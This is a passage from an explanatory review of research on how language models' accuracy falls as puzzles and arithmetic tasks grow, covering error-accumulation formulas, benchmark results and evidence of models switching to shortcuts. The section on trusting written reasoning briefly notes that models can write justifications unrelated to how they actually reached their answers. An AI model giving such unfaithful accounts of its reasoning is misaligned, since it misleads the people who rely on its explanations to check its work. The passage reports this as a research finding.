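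Verma separated the two by building two kinds of problem with almost the same density, about 2.67 clauses per variable. Each problem describes a network whose links can be on or off, and specifies for each point whether the number of its links that are on must be odd or even. Each link that is on is counted at both of its ends, so these numbers must add up to an even total. The problem requires an odd total, so the correct answer is always "unsatisfiable".

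When the network is shaped like a ladder, a solver can find the contradiction by working along it. The other kind of puzzle uses a densely interconnected network called an *expander*, and the shortest proof of the type these solvers use grows exponentially with the size of the network. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose reached on average 51 times as many dead ends on expanders as on ladders.

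Three models without special reasoning training then judged 60 problems of each kind from a single fixed prompt, with no solver to help them:

| Model | Ladder, easy for the solver (%) | Expander, hard for the solver (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 18 | +20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 47 | 30 | +17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 | 53 | −32 |

The largest gap was in the opposite direction from the one expected, with Llama 4 doing much better on the problems that are hard for the solver. The gap pooled over the three models was 1.7 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

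This is weaker evidence than the 51-fold difference suggests. The models' problems had only 12 to 30 variables. Glucose met three to four times as many dead ends on expanders at 12 to 24 variables, and about ten times as many at 36. The models also had to decide only whether a solution exists, so their scores partly reflect any bias toward one answer. Llama 4 got every solvable problem right but got every problem wrong in another, denser set of unsolvable ones, which would happen if it nearly always answered "satisfiable".

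In a second experiment, Verma changed how familiar a problem was without changing its size or difficulty. The experiment used five versions of the pigeon problem, with four to eight pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five in their standard form, but its accuracy fell to 7% when Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses. This fits the rarity hypothesis because the standard form is presumably more common in training data, though Verma did not measure rarity. The standard form may also be easier to read because its clauses are in order. Llama 4 scored close to zero on the standard form, so its accuracy had little room to fall on the shuffled form, where it also scored close to zero.

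### Models of autumn 2026

The newest models have largely outgrown some of these tests. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models in October 2026 on sliding-tile puzzles with a 4 × 4 board. The size parameter was the length of the shortest solution. Some boards also had one to three blocked cells. The models had to give the whole solution in one answer, without tools, and received a request for the shortest one. Each model made 960 attempts on boards needing 10 to 40 moves and 240 on boards needing 50 or 60:

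| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves (%) | Solved, 50–60 moves (%) | Extra moves, 10–40 | Extra moves, 50–60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100 | 100 | 8 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | 100 | 13 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84 | 67 | 31 | 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 | 64 | 28 | 182 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60 | 10 | 19 | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 12 | 20 | 145 |

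The last two columns give the average number of moves beyond the minimum in successful solutions. The top three models solved every board, but they used more than twice as many moves as necessary on the boards that needed the most moves. So whether they have a point of failure depends on the scoring. A test that accepted only the shortest solution would have failed Astra, OpenAI's model, on 73% of the boards needing 10 to 40 moves.

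The top models got their perfect scores on favourable boards. Cheng and Ling chose boards on which every move of a shortest solution brings a tile closer to its place. Many ordinary boards require the player to move tiles away from their places first, and the models might fail on some of those.

The weaker models still did clearly worse on puzzles with longer solutions. Among Luna's solutions that broke no rules, the share that reached the goal fell from 85% on 10-move boards to 42% on 40-move boards. Rarity was not measured, and puzzles with longer solutions are not necessarily rarer here. Bhatia's experiment with the same puzzle showed that random boards are hardly ever within 20 moves of being solved. If Luna had trained mostly on random boards without blocked cells, the 10-move boards, on which it did best, would have been the unfamiliar ones. Its training data may have had a different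 mix of boards.

Boards with blocked cells are another case in which a smaller puzzle is harder. Each blocked cell removes a tile, so a board with three has 12 tiles instead of 15. With solution lengths held equal, Luna solved 66% of the boards without blocked cells and 52% of those with three. The stronger Sonnet 5.5 scored about the same on both kinds of board.

Zebra puzzles still show an effect of size. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (September 2026) reports that its model's error rate nearly doubled on large puzzles, to 21.7%, but this does not establish the cause. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (November 2026), a language model translates the clues and a solver searches for the answer. Of the best system's 21 failures, 18 were due to the language model, which sometimes left out a call to the solver, for example.

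The strongest models also still fail on some puzzles that people write for each other. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.1 solved 74.8% of 255 such puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. These puzzles have no size parameter, so the scores don't show whether size or rarity caused the failures. The study also found that leaving out answers that time out inflates the accuracy of slow models. Larger instances usually take longer, so a size sweep that drops those answers could hide failures at the sizes where a model struggles.

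## What the shape of the accuracy curve shows

In many size sweeps, accuracy stays near 100% for several sizes and then drops to almost zero. A model that uses the same method at every size and occasionally makes a mistake can produce this curve, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model has switched to a worse method or stopped reasoning.

### A constant error rate

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles *t*, so the chance of success falls quickly:

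| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right (%) | 99.9% right (%) | 99.99% right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 | 97 | over 99 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 | 77 | 97 |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 1 | 36 | 90 |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 1 | 2 | 66 |

With the same 99.9% accuracy on every move, the model solves most eight-disk puzzles but almost no 12-disk ones. Much of the apparent cliff comes from plotting accuracy against the number of disks. The same results form a gentle curve when plotted against the number of moves.

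Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

If errors at each step are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore take about ten times as many steps, but in the Tower of Hanoi that adds only about three disks, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

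*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of key tokens accounts for most errors in ordinary text, so accuracy need not fall exponentially with length. This argument applies less to the Tower of Hanoi, where any wrong move can ruin the solution and the number of key tokens grows with the number of moves.

### Error rates that rise with length

Language models often do worse on long problems than a constant error rate would predict. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which required no planning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written steps, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns correctly.

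Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1. Models did worse when the history contained more wrong answers, but this can't explain why a model makes its first mistake.

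Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by wrong answers in the history. Among reasoning models given many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* tested the constant-error curve on 19 combinations of model and task. The tasks were addition, replacing each letter in a string with the next one, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics one position at a time. The curve did not fit any of the 19 combinations, including GPT-5 on the letter task. Accuracy stayed high for longer than the curve predicted and then fell faster.

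In another experiment, the researchers had models split the quantum strings into parts, multiply the parts in separate requests and join the results. This raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the problems right from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. If each position had a fixed chance of error, splitting would not have helped, because the total number of positions stays the same. The error rate per position must therefore depend on how much the model does at once.

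### Deriving a curve from small errors

*A model of errors in transformers*, by Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli, offers an explanation for this pattern in tasks that have one correct answer and repeat a simple operation on digits or other symbols from a small set. The size *c* is the length of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of moves in a puzzle.

To choose its next token, a transformer calculates a *vector*, which is a list of numbers, and picks a token whose own vector is close to it. The derivation compares these vectors with those of an imaginary transformer that always gets the task right:

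1. The difference between the real vector and the ideal one is the error. A small error does no harm, because the right token is still the closest. The model picks a wrong token only if the length of the error exceeds a threshold, τ.
2. The whole answer is right if even the largest error that occurs while the model writes it stays below τ.
3. The largest error can point in *q* independent directions, which roughly correspond to the wrong tokens that could plausibly take the right one's place. In each direction, its size varies from problem to problem according to a normal distribution with mean 0.
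4. The standard deviation of that distribution is σ*c*, so it grows in proportion to the size of the task. The reason is that a transformer gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and longer tasks contain more of them. If their effects all push in the same direction, twice as many tokens cause twice the error.
5. The average squared length of the largest error is then *q*σ²*c*². Dividing this by τ² gives *rc*², where *r* = *q*σ²/τ².

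The parameter *r* measures how noisy the model is on a task, not the chance of an error per step. Accuracy falls steeply around *rc*² = 1 because the typical largest error reaches the threshold there.

The sum of the squares of *q* independent standard normal variables has a chi-squared distribution with *q* degrees of freedom. The probability that the largest error stays below the threshold is therefore

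accuracy = P(χ²_*q* < *q* / (*rc*²)).

Raju and Netrapalli write this with gamma functions, as γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2), which also allows *q* to be a fraction.

### A worked example

With *q* = 2, the formula becomes simple:

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

This table uses *r* = 0.0001, so *rc*² = 1 at *c* = 100. The column for independent errors uses a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy as the *q* = 2 curve at *c* = 100.

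| Size *c* | Independent errors (%) | Formula with *q* = 2 (%) | Formula with *q* = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 89 | over 99 | over 99 |
| 50 | 80 | 98 | over 99 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 | 56 |
| 200 | 40 | 22 | 1 |
| 400 | 16 | 6 | under 1 |

When the size doubles from 50 to 100, accuracy falls by 35 points with *q* = 2 but by 17 points with independent errors. The drop is even steeper with *q* = 10. The model uses the same method at every size in all three columns.

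The formula also predicts that on very large tasks, doubling the size cuts accuracy to a quarter, because 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)) is close to 1/(*rc*²) when *c* is large. For other values of *q*, accuracy eventually falls in proportion to *c*^(−*q*). The main text of the paper gives an exponent of −2*q*, but this appears to be a slip, since the formula and the paper's appendix both give −*q*. Independent errors at a constant rate eventually lower accuracy faster than this. In the example, the curve for independent errors meets the *q* = 2 curve again at a size of about 1,000, where both are near 1%, and is lower from then on.

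### Testing the formula on eight tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning but without code. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each size of a task. The table shows the size at which the fitted curve falls to 50% for six of the eight tasks, calculated from the published values of *r* and *q*:

| Task | Size parameter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
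|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks | Moves requested | 69 | 37 | 130 |
| Reverse a list | Items | 67 | 72 | 170 |
| Add two numbers | Digits in each | 20 | 19 | Poor fit |
| Add by a prescribed method | Digits in each | 27 | 36 | 46 |
| Add two binary numbers | Digits in each | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Multiply by 7,869 | Digits in the other number | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The other two tasks were computing a chain of small multiplications and additions, and choosing items from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. Apart from one complete failure, the formula generally fitted well, though it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

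The Tower of Hanoi test is the most useful for the debate about rarity. Every puzzle had ten disks, and the models had to give only the first *c* moves. The disks were numbered in random order, so disk 7 might be the second smallest. A model that had memorized the usual list of moves would have to translate every move into the new labels.

The prompt also explained how to find each move. The model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. The smallest disk moves if this 1 is in the first place from the right, the second-smallest if it is in the second place, and so on. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk makes the twelfth move. Each disk visits the pegs in a fixed order.

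Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, even though the number of disks stayed the same and the models did not have to find a method. So the rarity of puzzles with more disks can't explain this collapse, and the Apple team's reports of a similar collapse do not by themselves show a failure to reason. But long lists of moves may also be rare in training data, and the test does not separate the effect of their rarity from the effect of their length.

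The fits are weaker evidence for the details of the derivation. If the effects of irrelevant tokens were independent instead of pushing in the same direction, the error would grow with the square root of *c*. Raju and Netrapalli found that this version fits the data equally well on average. They prefer the version with error proportional to *c* because it gives smaller values of *q*, which are easier to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. But *q* was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro on the same chain of calculations, so it does not depend only on the task.

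Other formulas can produce a similar drop. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* fitted four two-parameter curves to its data, and all four fit about equally well. Their estimates of where accuracy reaches 50% were never more than 15% apart. A good fit can therefore locate the drop quite precisely, but it isn't enough to establish the cause.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's additions

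The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where the model's accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The formula's derivation assumes that a model uses the same procedure at every problem size. To check whether Pro was switching between procedures, Raju and Netrapalli repeated the test with a prompt that set out a single procedure in seven steps.

The model had to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair up the digits, add each pair, handle the carries, reverse the result and join the digits. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so as not to trigger a familiar method. With these instructions, Pro's results followed the curve, but the fitted *q* was only 0.56, which makes little sense as a number of wrong tokens.

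This is the best evidence in the study that a model may change its method as problems grow. It supports part of the fallback hypothesis but does not show that Pro switched to a rule of thumb, or that the rarity of long sums made it switch. The prescribed method forced Pro to write out every step, which could have made its results more regular even if it had already been using a single method.

The erratic pattern may also depend on the prompt. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* put ten addition problems in each prompt. Pro's accuracy fell to 50% at about 344 digits, and the fitted curves matched the drop well. Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at 79 digits, compared with about 20 in Raju and Netrapalli's study. The reason for this difference is unclear.

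### Labelling each digit with its place

If errors come from attention to the wrong tokens, it should help to make the right tokens easier to find. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by having Flash turn each number into a polynomial, with the power of *x* marking the place of each digit. For example, 34 becomes 3*x* + 4 and 25 becomes 2*x* + 5. Their product is

6*x*² + 23*x* + 20.

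The model then carries from right to left. The 20 leaves 0 and carries 2. The 23 becomes 25, which leaves 5 and carries 2. The 6 becomes 8, so the answer is 850.

With this prompt, the length at which Flash's fitted curve reaches 50% rose from 8 digits to 17, beating Pro's 12 with the ordinary prompt. The numbers were no more common in the training data than before, and multiplying by writing out polynomials is surely less common than the standard method. The ordinary prompt also asked for intermediate products, so the gain did not come just from writing out steps.

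However, the new prompt also broke the calculation into smaller steps and included warnings to check the conversions carefully. A fairer test of the labels would use the same steps and warnings with and without the powers of *x*.

### Is there an architectural limit?

If noise in attention causes the errors, more training might reduce the noise, or it might be a limit of the transformer architecture. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for an architectural limit in *The Deterministic Horizon*. In their main task, a model rearranges a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours. The size parameter *d* is the smallest number of swaps needed. The accuracy of the 12 models they tested fell to 50% when *d* was between 19 and 31.

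They assume that the error rate per step rises steadily with the number of steps. For GPT-4o, they estimate a starting rate of 2% that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. This gives an accuracy of about

exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*(*d* + 1)),

which is 77% at 10 swaps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30. A constant error rate that also gives 50% at 22 swaps would give 73% at 10 and 39% at 30. The two curves are close enough that a small sweep could not tell them apart. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 problems, which was enough to reject a constant rate, though they describe the acceleration as modest.

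On problems that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning and 76% to 94% when they could use a program that searches for a solution. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point.

The main argument for an architectural limit comes from a training experiment. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions, and its accuracy on the larger problems rose by just 0.9 points. The result was similar whether the training set contained mostly easy problems, mostly hard ones or an even mixture. This is also evidence against the rarity hypothesis, because if rarity were the main cause of failure, making large problems more common in the training data should have helped.

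But 5,000 examples and one small model are not enough to establish a limit for transformers in general. The theoretical case for such a limit is also incomplete. The researchers estimate that the total capacity of attention far exceeds what the task requires, so they attribute the errors to a gradual loss of focus. They measured how widely attention was spread, and its growth accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors that their theoretical model requires. They attribute the rest to a decline in attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure separately.

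The swaps task also varies more than the number of steps. A list of eight items never needs more than 28 neighbouring swaps, so every problem with more swaps than that used a longer list. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from having to keep track of more items.

GPT-5's 2,176 additions show that a limit of 19 to 31 steps is not general either. The limit depends on the task and on what the researcher counts as a step. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) describes the decline with a separate number for each family of tasks. It also found that forcing models to write out the current state did not raise the point at which they failed.

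### How rarity could raise the noise rate

A good fit to any of these curves supports error accumulation, because a model that uses one method and makes small errors would produce that shape. But it doesn't rule out the weak form of the rarity hypothesis. Raju and Netrapalli estimate *r* separately for each task and model, and their formula doesn't explain its value. A model may be noisier on a kind of problem it has had little practice with. For a fixed *q*, quadrupling *r* would halve the size at which accuracy reaches 50% without changing the shape of the curve.

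Rarity could also make the noise increase with size. Suppose the effects of irrelevant tokens are independent, so that accuracy depends on *rc* instead of *rc*². If larger problems are rarer, and their rarity makes *r* rise in proportion to *c*, accuracy will again depend on *c*². The curve would be identical to one in which the effects add up and rarity has no influence. A sweep of a single task therefore couldn't distinguish these two explanations, however many prompts it used.

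Comparing tasks is more informative, but differences in difficulty are again a problem. All three models that Raju and Netrapalli tested did worse on binary addition than on decimal addition. Rarity could explain this, since long binary sums are probably rarer in training data and each column is simpler. But in a random binary sum, half the columns pass on an incoming carry, compared with a tenth in a decimal sum, so binary sums have longer chains of carries. Models may also lose track of their position more easily in long rows of 0s and 1s.

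The letter task has the same problem. With the full alphabet, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% at 19 letters. With an alphabet of only A, B, C and D, it fell to 50% at 12 letters. In this shorter alphabet, D becomes A. The shorter alphabet is less familiar, but its strings also contain more repeated letters.

A researcher could better test the effect of rarity by estimating *r* for common and rare versions of the same task. For example, the researcher could use the same Tower of Hanoi prompt with the disks numbered in order and in random order. A higher *r* for the random order would mean that unfamiliar labels make the model noisier, provided that looking up the labels adds little work. To test the rarity of larger puzzles, the researcher could ask for the first 100 moves with 10, 12 and 14 disks.

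*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* comes close to this second test, because each request was for just one move. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased, even though positions from larger puzzles are presumably rarer in training data. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, which suggests that its errors were mostly random rather than caused by particular unfamiliar positions. But each prompt included the rule for finding the move, so these results don't show whether rarity would matter when a model has to choose its own method.

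## Finding out whether the model has switched to a rule of thumb

An accuracy curve shows how often a model is right at each size, but not how it gets its answers. To test the fallback hypothesis, researchers have to compare the model's methods on small and large instances. If the model drops an exact method on large instances, its written reasoning may change from a full calculation to a guess, or its wrong answers may start to match those a particular shortcut would give. Different parts of the network may also become active.

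Such evidence shows a switch only if the model behaves differently on small instances. If the model uses the same shortcut at every size, the shortcut can explain its errors, but the model has not switched to it. To show that rarity caused a switch, a researcher also has to compare common and rare instances of the same size, since a model may abandon a long calculation just because it is long.

### Guessing about long strings

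The best evidence of a switch comes from *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026), which gave eight models an invented grammar and a string and asked whether the grammar generates the string. Suppose the rules are S → A B, A → t43 and B → t51. Starting from S, we can write A B, then replace A with t43 and B with t51, so the grammar generates "t43 t51" but not "t51 t43". The test used 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two others, and strings of 1 to 50 symbols.

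Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini (63.4%), o4-mini (59.2%), GPT-4.1 nano (54.1%) and GPT-4.1 (53.9%). Three small open models, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, scored between 47% and 49%. Accuracy fell as the grammars and the strings grew, and no model beat guessing on the largest grammars.

To find out how the three GPT-4.1 models got their answers, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the models' written reasoning into categories. A response was "rule-based" if it derived the whole string from the rules or proved that no derivation exists. It was "heuristic" if it relied on something else, such as the length of the string. A third category was for responses that proposed a program. The researchers also classified 62 responses by hand, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict on 83% of them.

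The share of rule-based responses peaked at very short strings, then fell quickly as all three models turned to guessing. Their responses stopped getting longer at about the same point, much as the chains of thought shrank on the Tower of Hanoi. Petty and colleagues measured this shift only against string length, though they describe similar changes with larger grammars.

The models' answers also suggest guessing. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered "yes" more often as the strings got longer, and nearly every time at 50 symbols. GPT-4.1 mostly answered "no" at every length. A model that searched for derivations and made occasional mistakes would probably miss some, but it would be unlikely to find one for almost every random string.

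This is good evidence that the models changed their approach, but not that rarity made them do so. The standard exact method takes work proportional to the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes about 1,000 times as much work as one of five. The models may have guessed because the exact method had become too long. GPT-5 also had to label a response "heuristic" if any guesswork went into its conclusion, even if the model had started a proper derivation before giving up and guessing.

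The novelty of the individual problems also can't explain the shift, because the short problems were almost certainly new to the models too. The researchers' formula gives at least 2^33 (about 8.6 billion) possible grammars with only three replaceable symbols and four final ones. Strings as long as those in the long problems could still be rare in the training data if the worked examples in textbooks and on the web are mostly short. The study did not test this, and the researchers note that they did not control for how familiar the task was.

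Training the two Gemma models on examples with correct answers, to make the task more familiar, made no significant difference. But the answers were only "yes" or "no", without derivations, so the training didn't show the models how to work out the answer.

Malek and colleagues also saw guessing in their tests of long but simple tasks. On logic problems, models looked for quick ways to rule out some of the four options, which worked only when the formulas were small. In travel planning, models sometimes tried a few routes at random and concluded that no route was possible. The researchers give examples but do not measure how often this happened at each problem size.

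### How far to trust written reasoning

A chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Models can add short numbers without writing any steps, so they can calculate things that never appear in their text. They can also write a justification that has little to do with their answer. Petty and colleagues think the risk is low in their test, because unfaithful reasoning has mostly appeared in experiments that push a model towards a particular answer, which their prompts did not do.

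A missing written derivation is stronger evidence of guessing when the string is long. Theoretical work suggests that a transformer can't solve this kind of problem in general without a chain of thought, and that the chain has to grow faster than the string. A model that writes only a few lines about a string of 50 symbols has probably not carried out the exact method, either in its text or internally. This argument doesn't apply to short sums, which a model can do without writing out the steps.

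A written derivation is weaker evidence that the model *did* use an exact method. The derivation may contain mistakes, and Petty and colleagues did not check for these on a large scale, so the real share of sound reasoning may be lower than they report. A correct answer is also weak evidence. In one response, the small DeepSeek model checked whether a string contained the symbol t27, which was not in the grammar. It did not find t27 and answered "no", which happened to be right.

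OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini. Both also used fewer tokens on longer strings, and Petty and colleagues conclude that the models must have been guessing too. Using too few tokens for the exact method implies that a model didn't complete it, but doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut from the start or stopped partway through.

### A shortcut that predicts its own errors

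Researchers can test for a shortcut without any written reasoning from the model if they can predict from the shortcut which problems the model will get wrong. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed such a shortcut for addition. A model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate the carries. Under the proposed shortcut, it looks only one column ahead.

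In 147 + 293, the hundreds digits add up to 3. The tens digits add up to 13, which carries 1 regardless of the units, so the first digit of the answer must be 4. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits also add up to 3, but the tens digits add up to 9, which carries only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so they carry and the answer is 402. A model that predicts the carry from the tens digits alone has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

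With random digits, this shortcut should get the first digit right about 95% of the time. It has to guess only when two digits sum to 9, which happens in 10% of cases. Baeumel and colleagues calculate a higher figure, 97.4%, because they treat all 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, when 9 is in fact the most common.

Mistral 7B got the first digit right in 94.6% of sums, which fits the corrected figure. Gemma 7B scored 97.1%, and with one solved example in the prompt both models scored at least 97.5%. These higher scores are better than a strict one-column shortcut could achieve, so the models probably make some use of the units as well. When they were about to write the first digit, a probe of their internal activity could recover the last digit of the answer up to 24% of the time, against 10% by chance.

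The shortcut does predict where the errors fall. The researchers made five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carrying, and both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits added up to 9. These sums were no longer than the others, and in one of the two sets nothing carried, so neither length nor the number of carries explains the errors.

The shortcut also becomes less reliable as problems get larger. When a model adds four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so any column sum that ends in 7, 8 or 9 forces a guess. With random digits, the chance of getting a digit right when adding *k* numbers (up to ten) is about

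1 − (*k* − 1)/20,

or 95% for two numbers, 85% for four and 65% for eight. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the first digit did fall as they added more numbers.

Longer numbers have a similar effect. A model that used this shortcut in every column would get about 0.95² = 90% of three-digit sums right, but only about 0.95⁹ = 63% of ten-digit sums. Accuracy can therefore fall on longer sums even if the model uses the same rule of thumb at every length.

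### Misplaced digits and missed carries

Frontier models make recognizable errors on long sums too. Bie and colleagues sorted the wrong answers from their tests with numbers of up to 100 digits, and two kinds of mistake explained most of them. One is a *misalignment*, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The other is a mistake in a borderline carry, where the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

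These two mistakes explained 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. An answer counted as a misalignment only if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen about 0.002% of the time with a random answer.

Estimation doesn't easily explain misalignments. An estimate of 555555 + 123456 would be near 700,000, but the misaligned answer is eight times too large. More likely, the model added column by column but lined up the wrong columns. The size of the shift also depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which group digits in threes, most often shifted by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models nearly always shifted by one.

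Mistakes in borderline carries are more ambiguous. They could come from slips in an exact method or from a shortcut that looks only one column ahead. A researcher could distinguish the two by comparing columns whose digits add up to 9 and receive a carry with columns whose digits add up to 10 and receive none. The shortcut gets the second kind right, whereas a model that slips near the boundary should have trouble with both.

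To test whether these mistakes were independent, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were close to what a fixed chance of error at each carry would produce, especially for Gemma 3 27B. This suggests that the models did not change their method partway through a sum. The test used only one number of carries, so repeating it with 5, 10 and 20 borderline carries would be needed to show whether the models use another method on short sums.

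### More noise, same method

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared smaller problems with larger ones in *The Shape of Addition*. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model, answer 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers without writing out any steps. When the model got a digit wrong, it was usually off by one. Wen and colleagues explain these errors with a quantity they call the *carry potential*.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is

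14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. The proposal is that the model tracks the potential itself, with some random noise, and then rounds down. A little noise doesn't change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can raise the value to 2 or more, so the model carries 2 instead of 1 and the next digit comes out one too high.

If δ is the part after the decimal point and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the chance of an error is

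Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than *z*. Errors should be common when the potential is near a whole number and rare when it is halfway between two. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern well, with σ at about 0.05.

The researchers then had the model add four and five numbers. The errors still clustered near whole numbers, but the estimated noise rose to 0.12 and 0.25. The formula gives these error rates per digit, in percent:

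| Distance of the carry potential from the nearest whole number | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 43 | 47 |

Accuracy falls sharply from left to right in the table, even though the table was calculated on the assumption that the model uses the same method throughout. The pattern persists, which is evidence against a switch, at least over this range. Wen and colleagues say that longer numbers also add noise, but the estimates here come from increasing how many numbers are summed. They did not measure rarity. Sums of five long numbers are presumably rarer than sums of three, so having less training on them might be one source of the extra noise.

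### Near misses in multiplication

Small errors in a product can look like the result of estimation. *Close enough?* gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models, which had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average.

But a single wrong digit can have the same effect. The correct answer to 47 × 36 is 1692. A model that answers 1672 is off by 1.2%, even if it got every other digit right. We have to look at the digits to tell an estimate from a slip.

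When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote still matched the correct one in parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. In the answer 1672, for example, it wrote 7 instead of 9. Chance would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the correct parity.

A rough estimate would not preserve the parity of the tens digit, so the model must have worked out something exact about the end of the number, even when it got the digit wrong. *Close enough?* suggests that the network represents a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself. Getting the parity right may not take much arithmetic, because the remainder of a product after division by 20 fixes both its last digit and the parity of its tens digit, and that remainder depends only on the remainders of the two numbers being multiplied. There are 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of these remainders, which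 a model could learn as a pattern and combine with a rough estimate of the product's size.

The model seemed to behave this way on smaller problems as well as large ones. On products of one- and two-digit numbers, where it got 66.6% right, 94% of its wrong tens digits had the right parity. On products of two three-digit numbers, it got only 26.5% right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. The comparison is imperfect because it uses different columns, but the results look more like one flawed method than a switch between two.

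In the leading digits of longer products, by contrast, most errors were off by one, as carrying mistakes would be (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column). But the carry formula from addition did not fit multiplication. On products of two-digit numbers, it predicted the errors worse than a flat line would. One reason may be that multiplication produces much larger carries.

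These findings do not hold for all small models. The wrong tens digits had the right parity in 69.5% of cases for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only 45.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 44.0% for Gemma 4 E2B, which is about chance. Qwen3.5-0.8B was also slightly more accurate overall than the 2B model, so a strong pattern in the errors does not go with better arithmetic.

### Shortcuts inside the network

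Researchers can look for a switch more directly by finding the parts of a network that produce an answer and disabling them. Nikankin and colleagues did this for short arithmetic problems in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They took a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the right answer became much less likely, that part was important.

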